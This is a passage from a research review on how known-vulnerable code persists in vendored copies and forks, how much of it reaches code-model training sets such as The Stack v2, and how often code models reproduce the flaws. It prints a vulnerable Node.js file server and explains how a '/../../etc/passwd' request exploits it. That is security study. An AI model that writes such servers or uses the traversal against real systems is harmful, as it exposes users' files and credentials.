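| All | 17,314 | 7.5 | 47.3% | 83.7% | 640 days |

Vendored libraries account for 88% of the commits. A language model classified the commits by kind, and it agreed with human labels on 82% of the 257 commits used to test it. Even with errors at that rate, vendored libraries would account for most of the commits.

The two percentages in each row are lower and upper bounds on the repair rate. If the payroll program's developers replace their old `accounts.py` with the exact file from the `ledgerlib` fix, both bounds include the repair. If they instead rewrite the unsafe query by hand, or copy a much later release in which `accounts.py` has changed again, only the upper bound includes it, because their file differs from the official fix. But the upper bound also includes cases where a developer renames a variable and leaves the unsafe query in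 place.

He and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range, not as a patch rate. Between 47% and 84% of the copying commits led to a repair, and the data can't narrow that range. The ten libpng projects suggest that most edits to a vulnerable file remove the flaw, but all ten involve the same file in one library.

Forks appear to do much better than vendored copies on the lower bound (71% against 44%), but the upper bounds are only three points apart. He and colleagues attribute the gap to missing metadata, which leaves owners of vendored copies with no notice that an update exists. The measurement may also explain part of the gap. A fork shares its history with the original, so it can merge the fix commit directly and end up with exactly the file that the lower bound requires. A project with a vendored copy is more likely to paste in a whole new release, which the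 lower bound may not count.

The median delay of 640 days, about 21 months, covers only the 13,585 commits for which the researchers could date both the original fix and a later change to the copy. It leaves out copies that nobody ever changed, at least 16% of the total, so it has the censoring problem described earlier. The later change also may not have been a repair. Even so, the delay is much longer than the medians of 151 and 249 days for direct Maven dependents, which also excluded projects that never updated.

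Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) reached a far bleaker result with a similar search. They traced 3,615 known vulnerabilities, each fixed by a change to a single file, and found copies of 3,014 of them. There were 3,044,644 copies in about 719,000 projects. In 94.4% of cases the vulnerable file had never changed since the project copied it. Another 2.3% had changed in some unknown way, and only 3.3% had become a fixed version. (The paper also gives this last figure as 1.3%, but its own counts make it 3.3%.)

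These results are compatible with He and colleagues' only because the two studies counted different things. He and colleagues searched only for the blob that each fix replaced, whereas the 2023 study also searched for every earlier version. A project that held the last version before a fix had probably copied or updated the file fairly recently, and may have been more likely to do so again. The 2023 study also excluded projects that had since deleted the file, although deleting it removes the flaw too. And it counted individual files in projects instead of commits, so a single commit that added a large library could contribute many copies. Someone would have to run both searches on the same flaws to find out how much of the gap these differences explain.

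In the 2023 study, half of the repaired files received their fix within 80 days, but in projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, half of the flaws stayed for more than three years. Popular projects were not necessarily slower to fix flaws. The median project in the whole set was active for only one month, and a project that lasts a month either fixes a flaw within that month or never does, so long delays can appear only in longer-lived projects.

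### PointCloudLibrary's copy of zlib

CVE-2016-9840, an error in pointer arithmetic, survived for nearly nine years in the copy of zlib inside PointCloudLibrary, which processes 3D scans. Ubuntu's *USN-4246-1* described how an attacker could use the flaw to crash zlib or possibly run code, and announced a corrected zlib package on 22 January 2020. An ordinary system update could fix the system's shared copy of zlib but not PointCloudLibrary's private copy, which kept the flaw until a contributor noticed it and proposed a patch in March 2025.

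Two months later the copied code received its own CVE number. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4638* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, with a CVSS version 3 score of 9.8. OSV's *CVE-2025-4640* (2025) records another flaw in PointCloudLibrary that lets a program write outside its allotted memory. It also affects only builds that use the bundled zlib. A scanner that finds PointCloudLibrary in a manifest can now warn about both flaws, but not about the same zlib files in another project that has no CVE record of its own.

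By then, many users were no longer affected. PointCloudLibrary has used the system's zlib by default since version 1.14.0, and according to both entries, the flaws matter only in older versions or when someone deliberately selects the bundled copy. Ordinary builds could therefore leave out the old file while it remained in the public repository. A crawler gathering training data would still have collected the file if it downloaded the repository before the patch.

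### Active forks and dormant forks

Developers of active forks spend much of their effort on porting fixes. He et al. examined 3,660 commits in which developers copied code and explained why. Of these, 57% moved a patch from one project or branch to another. In one, the developers of a Linux kernel fork copied a fix for the ext4 file system and cited the original commit. About 46% of such commits included a citation like this, which lets later maintainers check exactly which fixes the fork has.

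Even so, active forks miss many fixes. In *PaReco* (2022), Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues studied 182 pairs of original projects and diverged forks that developers had updated within the previous six months. They collected 8,323 pull requests that seemed to fix bugs in one member of a pair, then searched the other for the faulty and corrected lines. Their tool compared short sequences of lines, ignoring comments and differences in spacing, so unlike a hash search it could recognise a fix in a file that had changed elsewhere. In a manual check, 91% of the patches it marked as relevant really were, and it found 80% of all relevant patches.

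Most of the fixes did not apply to the other project, often because the affected file no longer existed there or was in a language the tool could not read. Of the 2,225 that did apply, the other project had the fix in 1,116 cases, lacked it in 1,008 and had only part of it in 101. Nearly all the missing fixes were missing from the forks. In 89% of the pairs the two projects shared no maintainer, so a fork's developers would have had to find the useful fixes among everything else that changed in the original.

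The missing fixes had been available for 52 weeks on average. He and colleagues give the median from the same research as 27 weeks, so a minority of very old omissions must pull the average up. Ramkisoen and colleagues measured from the day one project merged a fix to the latest commit of the other project that still lacked it. None of these patches had fully arrived by then, so the eventual delay could only be longer. They also included bugs of every kind, and security fixes may reach forks sooner. Their main example is a correction for a compiler warning in keyboard firmware, which a fork's developers could reasonably ignore.

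Most forks that contain known vulnerabilities are not active. In 2022, Reid and colleagues grouped related repositories together, which reduced the 1,614 projects with the recent OpenSSL flaw to 132. Of these, 64 had a commit in the previous 18 months and 23 had one in the previous six months. Of the 121 projects that still had the Heartbleed flaw seven years after the fix, 110 were forks whose owners had done nothing with them since before the fix, three were dormant copies, and eight showed some activity from 2017 or later.

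A dormant fork can still cause harm if someone revives it or copies from it. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* found 1,113 projects with a vulnerable file from RIOT, an operating system for small devices, and only one with the fixed version. Many of the vulnerable projects looked like abandoned forks that had added features of their own. A developer who needs one of those features has a reason to reuse the old code, and would get the flaw with it.

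### Which copies matter to users

A vulnerable copy endangers users only if somebody builds it into a program that people run. Wyss and colleagues compared npm packages with similar names and found 6,292 clones, up to 207 of which contained a flaw that `npm audit` could not detect. They inspected 20 of the suspected cases by hand and confirmed the hidden flaw in 18, so the count of 207 is roughly right. But few of those packages seem to have had real users. npm's developers estimate that a package with fewer than 50 downloads a day probably has none, because automated systems download everything, and only eight of the 207 exceeded that level.

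The 2023 study by Reid and colleagues found much the same across public repositories. The median project with a copied flaw had seven commits, one author and no stars. Only 2,021 of the roughly 719,000 projects had 100 stars or more. Those projects averaged 6.3 vulnerable files each and held about 0.4% of all the copies. Stars are a crude measure of use, because a company may depend on an obscure repository, but the great majority of these files are probably in student exercises, experiments and abandoned projects.

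The remainder includes some very widely used software. Four of the 132 distinct projects with the OpenSSL flaw had more than 10,000 stars. He and colleagues found 65 cases in which a known-vulnerable file had entered a project that Linux distributions or other package collections ship. The exact fixed file had not appeared in any of them, and only seven showed a change that could plausibly have been a repair. They could not confirm in each case that the copied file was part of the distributed program, so some of the 65 may resemble the later versions of PointCloudLibrary.

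Popular projects can also update copied code quickly. GDAL, a library for geographic data, includes its own copy of the image library LibTIFF, and its maintainers updated that copy three days after a security fix appeared. But the fix took at least 61 more days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

Telling a project about a flaw helps if someone still maintains it. In 2022, Reid and colleagues prepared patches for 82 projects that had a vulnerable copy of libpng and at least one commit in the previous 18 months. GitHub's Dependabot had not reported the flaw in any of the projects it covered, although it had reported other problems in several. Seven maintainers accepted the patch, one upgraded the library and two chose to keep the vulnerable code. The other 72 did not respond within the two weeks the researchers waited. In 2023, the team contacted popular projects that published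 a security address. Two-thirds replied, and half had fixed or removed the vulnerable file within a month. In projects like these, vulnerable copies seem to persist in large part because nobody has alerted the maintainers.

Different copies matter for training data, because a model can learn from a file whether or not anyone has ever run it. The hundreds of thousands of dormant projects therefore matter if the collector includes them. Taking all public code would include them, but selecting only repositories with many stars would exclude most of them. Some of the files come from package managers rather than manual copying. Of the 741,433 vulnerable JavaScript copies in the 2023 study, 67% were in package-manager folders that developers had committed with their own code. A scanner may be able to use the manifest beside such a folder to warn the developers, but an old package stays readable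 in the repository until someone replaces it, and often in the history after that.

The number of copies also varies widely between flaws. Of the 3,014 copied vulnerabilities, 305 had a single copy, while 380 had more than a thousand. Excluding files that npm had installed, the most copied flaw was in Fat Free CRM, a program for managing customer relations. The flaw let a malicious website send requests in a logged-in user's name, and the researchers found 87,808 copies of the vulnerable file.

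## How much known-vulnerable code is in training datasets

The old copies in dormant projects can affect a code model only if they are in its training data. For most models, nobody outside the company can check whether they are. Outsiders can check The Stack v2, a dataset used to train the StarCoder2 code models, because BigCode published a list of its files and the method used to build it. BigCode is an open research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the AI platform Hugging Face.

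### How BigCode built The Stack v2

BigCode took the source code for The Stack v2 from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that regularly copies public repositories (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). Starting from the archive's September 2023 release, the team took the most recent copy of every GitHub repository and kept only the latest commit on its main branch.

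This does not keep out all old vulnerable versions. A project's latest commit normally contains all its fixes, but the latest commit of a fork that its owner abandoned in 2018 still contains its 2018 files. Active projects can be out of date too. PointCloudLibrary still had its flawed zlib file in September 2023.

The team then checked licences. GitHub's records listed no licence for 97% of the repositories, so they ran a licence detector on files such as `LICENSE` and `README` and applied the result to the files around them. They excluded code under commercial licences and under copyleft licences, which require derived works to use the same terms. They kept files with no licence, so a copyleft file pasted into another project without its licence could still get in.

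Next came near-deduplication. BigCode's software broke each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimated how many of these runs two files had in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of runs in the two files. If each file has 1,000 different runs and they share 950, the similarity is 950/1,050, or about 0.90. The software grouped files with a similarity of about 0.7 or more and kept one from each group, preferring files from repositories with more stars and forks, then files with later commits. A typical security fix changes only a few lines, so the flawed and repaired versions of a file are usually in the same group.

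Other rules removed files unlikely to teach a model much, such as program-generated files, files with more than 100,000 lines, and files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters. The team also replaced passwords and access keys with placeholders. This protects the people who published them by accident, but the model can still learn to write passwords into source code.

BigCode scanned for malware and removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total. But malware scanners look for code written to do harm, and a vulnerability is normally a mistake. None of the steps compared files with a list of known vulnerabilities or ran a static analyser to find insecure patterns.

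BigCode trained the biggest StarCoder2 model on a dataset covering 619 programming languages. It trained the two other models on a smaller dataset, which covers 17 widely used languages along with documentation and configuration files.

The successor, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), draws on 224 million GitHub repositories. Hugging Face downloaded them directly, finishing in August 2025, and again took only the latest commit of each. The filters are similar to the previous version's and don't check for vulnerabilities, but the team skipped forks with fewer than five stars. That should exclude most dormant forks, but not library files that developers have pasted into their own projects. Those projects can be obscure. The first few repositories in the dataset's preview include a practice navigation bar and a music survey, neither of which has any stars.

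### What the leading laboratories disclose

Much less is public about the data behind the strongest models. According to Lozhkov and colleagues, as of early 2024 OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini. The developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder had released their models' parameters but not the training data. A few research projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, had released both. In 2026, Hugging Face still says that the developers of most code models never release their training data.

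Developers sometimes publish a summary of their training data. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data contained 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, in 87 programming languages. But they could not examine the files, so they could not tell whether low-quality code in the model's output came from the training data.

The figures below come from open datasets. A closed dataset could contain a larger or smaller share of known-vulnerable files, and the leading laboratories may already filter out such files or may never have tried.

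### Matching files to their later fixes

BigCode published an identifier for every source file in The Stack v2, which allowed Jahanshahi and Mockus to search it for known-vulnerable snapshots. They used World of Code, the collection of public git histories described earlier, which by then contained over 26 billion blobs. Their search had four steps:

1. Take the git hash of each blob in the dataset and look it up in World of Code.
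2. Find every commit, in any public project, that replaced this blob with a newer version.
3. Search the messages of those commits for words that suggest a bug fix, such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "patch".
4. Search the same messages for a CVE number.

Because the second step covers every public project, it can find a fix that never reached the repository the dataset copied from. For example, if The Stack v2 took a file from a dormant fork, and the original project replaced that exact version of the file in a commit called "Fix CVE-2020-1234", the search marks the fork's file as vulnerable.

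About 2.5% of the blobs had no matching commit. Jahanshahi and Mockus estimated the remaining search results, shown in the table, from samples of one in 128.

| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Blobs in the set | 583 million | 87 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of the blobs with a newer version, share replaced in an apparent bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Of the blobs replaced in an apparent bug fix, share with a CVE number in the message | 2.4% | 1.9% |

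(The two 17.3% figures match by coincidence.) For the smaller set, the researchers then checked every blob instead of a sample. They found 19,944 blobs that had been replaced in commits mentioning a CVE number. These 11,907 commits mentioned 6,947 different CVEs.

Half of the commits that replaced an old version with a newer one dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before BigCode's snapshot. In these cases, the dataset contained the old version because some project had kept it after the better one was public, so slow patching by the original maintainers can't account for its presence.

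The smaller set also contains many copied files. Jahanshahi and Mockus found 11.3% of its blobs in more than one project, and for 62% of these, The Stack v2 lists a different project from the one where the file first appeared. A filter that searched a vulnerability database for each file's listed project would often check the wrong project. About 286,000 of the blobs first appeared in projects with restrictive licences, although BigCode had classed these blobs as permissive or unlicensed.

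The smaller set's lower share of buggy files is more likely due to the choice of languages than to deduplication, the explanation Jahanshahi and Mockus give. By their own description, both training sets derive from the same near-deduplicated collection. The comparison is also unreliable, because they expected the larger set to contain all of the smaller one but found an overlap of only 26%.

### Why the sampled blob counts are too high

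The paper advises readers to multiply the sample counts by 128 to get totals for the whole dataset. That works for the first two rows of the table, where the researchers sampled blobs at random. For the last two rows, however, they sampled one in 128 of the *commits* that replaced a blob and listed every blob those commits replaced.

If 20 projects each replace the same old file in a separate commit, the file has 20 chances to enter the sample, and multiplying by 128 counts it almost 20 times on average. The sample from the larger set lists 5,068,635 replaced blobs. Multiplying by 128 gives 649 million blobs with a newer version, more than the 583 million blobs in the whole dataset. The estimate from the blob sample is 101 million blobs with a newer version.

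The CVE counts for the smaller set can be checked against the complete count:

| Smaller set | In the sample | Multiplied by 128 | Complete count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits that mention a CVE | 83 | 10,624 | 11,907 |
| Blobs those commits replaced | 756 | 96,768 | 19,944 |
| Different CVEs | 78 | 9,984 | 6,947 |

The estimate for commits is fairly close, as expected, but the one for blobs is almost five times too high. Chance may account for some of the excess, because a single commit that updates a bundled library can replace hundreds of files. The CVE estimate is also too high because several commits can fix the same flaw.

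Nobody has published a complete count for the larger set. Its sample lists 20,765 blobs with a CVE fix. Scaling that count to the full set gives 2.7 million blobs, or 0.46%, but the true share is very likely much lower.

The same problem affects the percentages in the last two rows of the first table. They give extra weight to files that many commits replaced, so they are only rough indications.

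### What the search misses and what it wrongly includes

A search for CVE numbers misses every fix whose commit message does not contain one, and there are probably many. Robinson and colleagues found that most flaws in npm packages have a fix before they become public. A maintainer who fixes a flaw at that stage may not have a CVE number yet, or may leave it out to avoid alerting attackers. However, the search can still find the vulnerable file if a single commit in any project mentions the number. If the original maintainers wrote only "validate input length", a developer who later updated a copy may have written "update zlib for CVE-2016-9840", which would lead the search to the old file.

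Security fixes without a CVE number are probably among the apparent bug fixes, which account for roughly 1.5% of all blobs in the smaller set (14.4% of 10.2%). Most of these must be fixes for ordinary bugs, such as a misplaced button or a wrong date format, so security fixes without a CVE number should account for well below 1.5% of all blobs in that set.

The method also can't find flaws in code that nobody has corrected. In the smaller set, 53% of the blobs are files that nobody changed after creating them. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that most of these had little or no use, since frequently used code rarely works perfectly in its first version.

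The search also overcounts, because a commit that mentions a CVE number often changes files that never had the flaw. Developers tend to update tests, documentation and the changelog along with the code, and the search counts the old version of each as vulnerable if it is in the dataset. In the sample from the larger set, the average commit with a CVE number replaced about 25 blobs. The median npm fix was only 10 lines long, so most of those 25 files are very unlikely to have contained the flaw. Many of these commits probably updated an entire library at once.

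Some commits mention a CVE without fixing it. They may add a test for the flaw or a demonstration of an attack. A commit with the message "Revert fix for CVE-2020-1234" replaces the safe version of the file with the vulnerable one.

Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 randomly chosen commits by hand and found that three were not clearly bug fixes. With so few commits, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The check covered bug fixes in general, and they did not test how many of the 19,944 blobs contained the flaw named in the commit message. They left it to future work to measure how many known vulnerabilities the search had missed.

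The count is also out of date, because it used a version of World of Code from about the same time as the dataset, and people have disclosed many more flaws since then.

Researchers could repeat the search on The Stack v3 after some preparation. The dataset identifies files by a plain hash of their text, whereas git adds a short header before hashing, so the identifiers do not match those in World of Code. But the full corpus includes the text, from which researchers could compute the git hash for most files. Hugging Face also lists every repository in which a file occurs and marks files that appear to be vendored, which would make it easier to see how the flawed files got into the dataset.

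### Known vulnerabilities compared with insecure patterns

The complete count gives 19,944 of 87,175,702 blobs, which is about 0.023%, or roughly one in 4,400. Each blob counts once however many projects contain it, so the LZ4 file found in 36,284 projects adds no more to the total than a file found in one. This is the right way to count here because a deduplicated dataset also contains each file only once.

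Insecure patterns are much more numerous. Improta and colleagues ran Semgrep on 4.41 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack for an experiment on filtering. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, but more than half of the problems it found were lapses in good practice, such as opening a text file without specifying its encoding. Only 20% of the flagged functions, or about 1% of all the functions, had a security problem. The most common security problem was unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. SQL injection was also among the five most common.

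For *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of documented functions from GitHub. Bandit flagged 6,965, or about 6%. The researchers did not check these by hand and expected some to be false alarms.

The two tools count different things as security problems, which probably explains part of the gap between 1% and 6%. Bandit treats a web request without a time limit as a security problem. Semgrep also flags such requests, but the rules that Improta and colleagues used file the warning under good practice rather than security. The choice of tool can make an even bigger difference. In an earlier study that Improta and colleagues cite, the analyser Pylint flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three datasets, largely because of bad indentation and long lines.

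Some researchers report the number of vulnerabilities instead of the share of code affected. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports 42,753 vulnerabilities in Py150k, another Python dataset. We can't convert this count into a percentage of files, because one file may have several vulnerabilities. In Semgrep's results, for instance, the average flagged function had 1.4 problems.

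| What the researchers counted | Dataset | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later replaced in a commit that mentions a CVE | The Stack v2, smaller set | File versions | 0.023% |
| Flagged by Semgrep for security | The Stack, Python | Functions | About 1% |
| Flagged by Bandit | CodeSearchNet, Python | Functions | About 6% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of files and the other two are shares of functions. Suppose every file had ten functions. If 1% of functions are insecure, the share of files containing one ranges from 1%, if the insecure functions are concentrated in as few files as possible, to 10%, if no file has more than one. Similarly, if each known-vulnerable file has one flawed function, then 0.023% of files corresponds to 0.0023% of functions. Using the same unit for both would therefore leave the gap the same or make it wider.

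The samples also differ in content. Semgrep and Bandit scanned only Python, while the smaller set covers 17 languages and includes documentation, which has no vulnerabilities. If half of its files were documentation or configuration, the share among the remaining files would double to about 0.046%. Improta and colleagues left out tests, long functions and functions without a description, so the functions they kept may be more or less secure than average.

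Insecure patterns would still be more common than known vulnerabilities even if both methods had large errors. If the CVE search found only one in ten of the known-vulnerable snapshots, the true share would be 0.23% of files. That is 0.023% of functions, assuming ten functions per file and one flawed function per vulnerable file. If nine in ten of Semgrep's security warnings were false, 0.1% of functions would still have an insecure pattern, about four times the share with a known vulnerability.

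Removing the identified snapshots would therefore leave almost all of the insecure code in the training data. In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 database queries were unsafe, and 20 of those 700 were in known-vulnerable snapshots. At the measured rates, and assuming ten functions per file, the number in such snapshots would be closer to two. Removing those two would lower the unsafe share from 70% to 69.9%.

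The proportion may be quite different for flaws that analysers seldom recognise, such as a missing permission check or a pointer arithmetic mistake like the one in zlib. The 19,944 blobs could include many such flaws that a pattern filter would miss.

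## Whether models reproduce the vulnerable code they were trained on

A flawed file in a training set matters only if it changes what the model writes, which can happen in two ways. The model may *memorise* the file and reproduce it almost exactly, including the flaw. Or it may *generalise*, learning an insecure pattern from thousands of similar files and using it in new code. Deleting known-vulnerable snapshots should reduce memorisation of flawed code but barely affect generalisation.

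The most direct way to test whether flawed training code makes a model write flawed code is to train the same model with and without it. That is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with commercial models, so many researchers study models that are already trained. They compare what a model writes with what its training data contained, or probably contained, without changing that data.

### A file server copied since 2010

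Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed one insecure pattern from a snippet published in 2010 to the output of chatbots. The pattern is a small web server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The server should hand out files from one public folder and nothing else. Here is a simplified version:

```javascript
http.createServer((req, res) => {
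  const asked = url.parse(req.url).pathname;
  const file = path.join("/home/myapp", asked);
  res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
}).listen(8080);
```

`path.join` joins the folder and the requested path, then resolves any `..`, which means "go up one folder". A visitor who asks for `/../../etc/passwd` makes the server build `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd`, which resolves to `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. Security researchers call this weakness path traversal (CWE-22). An attacker can use the same method to read the server's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Because this version loads the whole file into memory before sending it, an attacker can also crash the server by asking for an endless file such as `/dev/urandom`.

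Developers have argued for years about whether this code is safe. The oldest copy the researchers found is on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing short pieces of code, where it has 543 stars and 204 forks. Different commenters pointed out the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018. Someone replied to each of the last two warnings, insisting that the code was safe, and one of those people had tested it. But browsers and the command-line tool curl simplify an address before sending it, so a request for `/../../etc/passwd` leaves the tester's computer as `/etc/passwd` and the attack fails. The attack works from a program that sends the address unchanged.

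Mozilla's developer documentation included the vulnerable code from 2015 until someone fixed it in 2022. The code also appeared in several programming courses and on a page of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that had more than 758,000 views. The Stack Overflow copy was still vulnerable when the researchers published their work.

To count the copies in real projects, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files containing the relevant function names. The static analyser Semgrep flagged 8,397 of these files, and the researchers could run 4,489 of those automatically. They requested a test file outside the public folder from each running server, and 1,756 servers returned it. This is much firmer evidence than a Semgrep warning. The count is probably too low, since GitHub's search returns only some of the matches. Of 30 popular projects that would not start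 automatically, nine proved vulnerable when the researchers ran them by hand.

The researchers sent 464 reports, most with a proposed patch, and 63 led to a fix. Maintainers of very popular projects were more responsive. The researchers contacted 31 of them privately, and 13 fixed their code.

Few of these copies have a later fix or a CVE number, so a filter built from known vulnerabilities would leave nearly all of them in a training set. A static analyser could find many of them, as Semgrep did, but the attack failed on 61% of the flagged servers that ran.

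### Chatbots asked to write the same server

The researchers then asked eight chatbot configurations for a static file server that used no third-party libraries. They repeated each request ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting servers.

| Request | Vulnerable servers, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 |
| A follow-up asking the chatbot to secure that server | 42 |
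| A secure file server from the start | 56 |

Neither GPT-3.5 nor the Copilot chatbot in "balanced" mode produced a safe version in any of these conditions. Asking for secure code at the start worked less well than asking afterwards, perhaps because finding a flaw in existing code is easier than avoiding it while writing.

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the many copies have contaminated the models. That is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it, because they did not check the training data and a model could make the mistake without copying it. Joining a folder name to the requested path is the obvious way to write a file server, and it is easy to overlook how the two ordinary functions involved interact. Whoever wrote the 2010 snippet presumably made the mistake without copying it either. A better test would compare this mistake with one that is equally easy to make but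 rare on GitHub. If chatbots made both equally often, the number of copies would not matter much.

Even if the copies are the cause, the researchers could not tell whether the GitHub projects or the teaching material had more influence. Cleaning every repository would still leave the Stack Overflow answers and the tutorials, which language models also learn from.

The chatbots in this test are also several generations old, so the 95% failure rate is not a reliable estimate for current models. A new version of a coding assistant can handle some weaknesses better and others worse. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer version of Copilot on the Python prompts from an earlier study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from about 37% to 27% overall, and from 12 of 30 to 3 of 25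 for path traversal. Some of the path traversal drop may be an artefact, because the researchers had to replace the analysis rule for one of the two scenarios. For unsafe deserialization, the share rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57.

Outsiders can't tell what caused these changes. GitHub may have altered the training data, the model, or a filter that blocks bad suggestions after the model writes them. The rate of insecure output is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned from any particular file.

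### Replaying a programmer's mistake

A more systematic approach starts from flaws that programmers wrote in real code. For `ledgerlib`, a researcher would take the old version of `accounts.py`, delete the unsafe query and everything after it, and ask the model to continue. The model has repeated the flaw if it joins the strings again, and has written the fix if it uses `name = ?` and passes the name separately.

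Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot on 153 known vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. Copilot exactly reproduced the vulnerable code in 35 cases and the fixed code in 31. Three programmers then examined the other 87 suggestions, without knowing which version was which, and judged 16 equivalent to the vulnerable code and 8 to the fix. In total, Copilot reproduced the flaw in 51 cases (33.3%) and the fix in 39 (25.5%).

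The researchers conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because it avoided the flaw in most cases. But they included only cases in which a human had already failed, so the human failure rate was necessarily 100%. A second programmer of equal ability would also have avoided some of these flaws. A fair comparison would need to include cases where humans wrote the code correctly. The researchers also did not check Copilot's suggestions for other vulnerabilities, so the 63 that matched neither version may not be safe.

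The gap between 51 and 39 could easily be due to chance. If Copilot were equally likely to write either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

A model can repeat some of these flaws without having memorized the vulnerable file. In one case, the vulnerability was a missing check, which the fix inserted between two existing lines. When the researchers cut the file at that point, Copilot continued with the next existing line, which they counted as repeating the flaw. Any model will tend to leave out a check if nothing in the preceding code indicates that one is needed. Copilot never wrote the fix for improper input validation, where the flaw is often a missing check. For integer overflows and null pointer errors, it wrote the fix more often than the flaw.

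Asare and colleagues doubt that this was mainly memorisation, because GitHub had reported that Copilot copies longer snippets from its training data only about 1% of the time. But that figure describes ordinary use, when programmers are mostly writing something new. Copilot is much more likely to reproduce its training data when it is given the first half of a widely copied file.

The dates in the sample don't settle the question either. Copilot wrote the fix for 16% of the vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% of those published in 2019, while the share of cases in which it repeated the flaw stayed at about a third. If Copilot learned fixes mainly from copies, it might be expected to fix more of the older vulnerabilities, because their fixes had had longer to spread. But the sample has only 51 cases from 2017 and 32 from 2019, so the difference may depend heavily on which flaws happened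 to be in each group.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) had seven models complete code at the locations of 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. For each bug, they also had the models complete code just before a correct statement of the same kind, usually from the same file. All seven models did worse where programmers had made mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line in only 12% of those places, compared with 30% of the others. Lines that are hard for people seem to be hard for models too, regardless of what code the models have seen.

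In their results, GPT-4o wrote the exact bug in 27.8% of cases and the exact fix in 27.7%. It therefore reproduced one or the other more than half the time, but reproduced only 34% of the ordinary lines. It was the only model that matched the bug or the fix more often than the ordinary lines. This may be because GPT-4o had seen Defects4J itself, which supplies both the buggy and the fixed code for every bug.

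Guo and colleagues treat every exact match as a sign of memorisation, but they did not check the training data. A short, predictable line can match without having been memorised. They repeated the test with bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen, and reported similar patterns. This suggests models can make the same mistake as a programmer without having seen it.

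### Simple bugs and the effect of a comment

The largest replay uses what researchers call "simple, stupid bugs", which are mistakes in a single statement, such as calling the wrong method or using `width` instead of `height`. They are easy to fix but can take a long time to find, and static analysers generally miss them.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) started with 63,923 such bugs from popular Java projects. They discarded bugs whose fixing commit changed anything else, since the other changes might have hinted at one answer. Removing duplicates then left 16,899 pairs of a bug and its fix. The table compares their result for the largest Codex model with the exact matches from the two other replays.

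| Replayed code | Model | Exact flaw | Exact fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 C and C++ vulnerabilities | GitHub Copilot | 22.9% | 20.3% | 56.9% |
| 546 Java bugs | GPT-4o | 27.8% | 27.7% | 44.5% |
| 16,899 simple Java bugs | Codex (Davinci) | 26.3% | 13.4% | 60.2% |

Codex wrote nearly two bugs for every fix. The other eight models in the study wrote between 1.3 and 2.1 bugs per fix. Larger models did somewhat better within each family. In the CodeGen family, for example, the ratio fell from 1.94 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the largest.

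This is odd if the models were just reproducing their training data. Developers had fixed all these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the data for Codex in 2020 or later. Jesse and colleagues therefore expected that any of these files in Codex's training data were most likely the fixed versions. But forks and pasted files can preserve the old version for years after the original project fixed it, so the dates alone don't show which version a model was trained on.

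Jesse and colleagues also changed the prompt, but not the model. They used another program to write a short comment describing the next few lines of code, and inserted it just before the point where Codex had to continue.

| Prompt | Bugs | Fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| With a comment generated from the fixed code | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| With a comment generated from the buggy code | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |

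The second row makes Codex look better than it is, because a comment derived from the correct code can give away the answer. But even a comment derived from the buggy code increased the number of fixes by 71%. The number of bugs rose too, as Codex produced fewer irrelevant lines. PolyCoder and CodeGen did not share this benefit, and a comment based on the bug made their ratios worse. Codex had the same training data in all three conditions, so it was able to write the extra fixes even though it didn't write them with the original prompt. A model's output depends on the surrounding code as well as on its training data, much as the Codex paper found when it put subtle bugs in the prompt.

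### Testing whether a model had seen the bug

None of these replays shows which version the model had seen. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2 for each version in the same 16,899 pairs. Such a test requires open training data, which only two of the top 50 code models in one public ranking had, both of them versions of StarCoder2.

They tested the three StarCoder2 models, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They also tested JetBrains's Mellum-4B and Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, both of which drew heavily on The Stack v2 for their code training.

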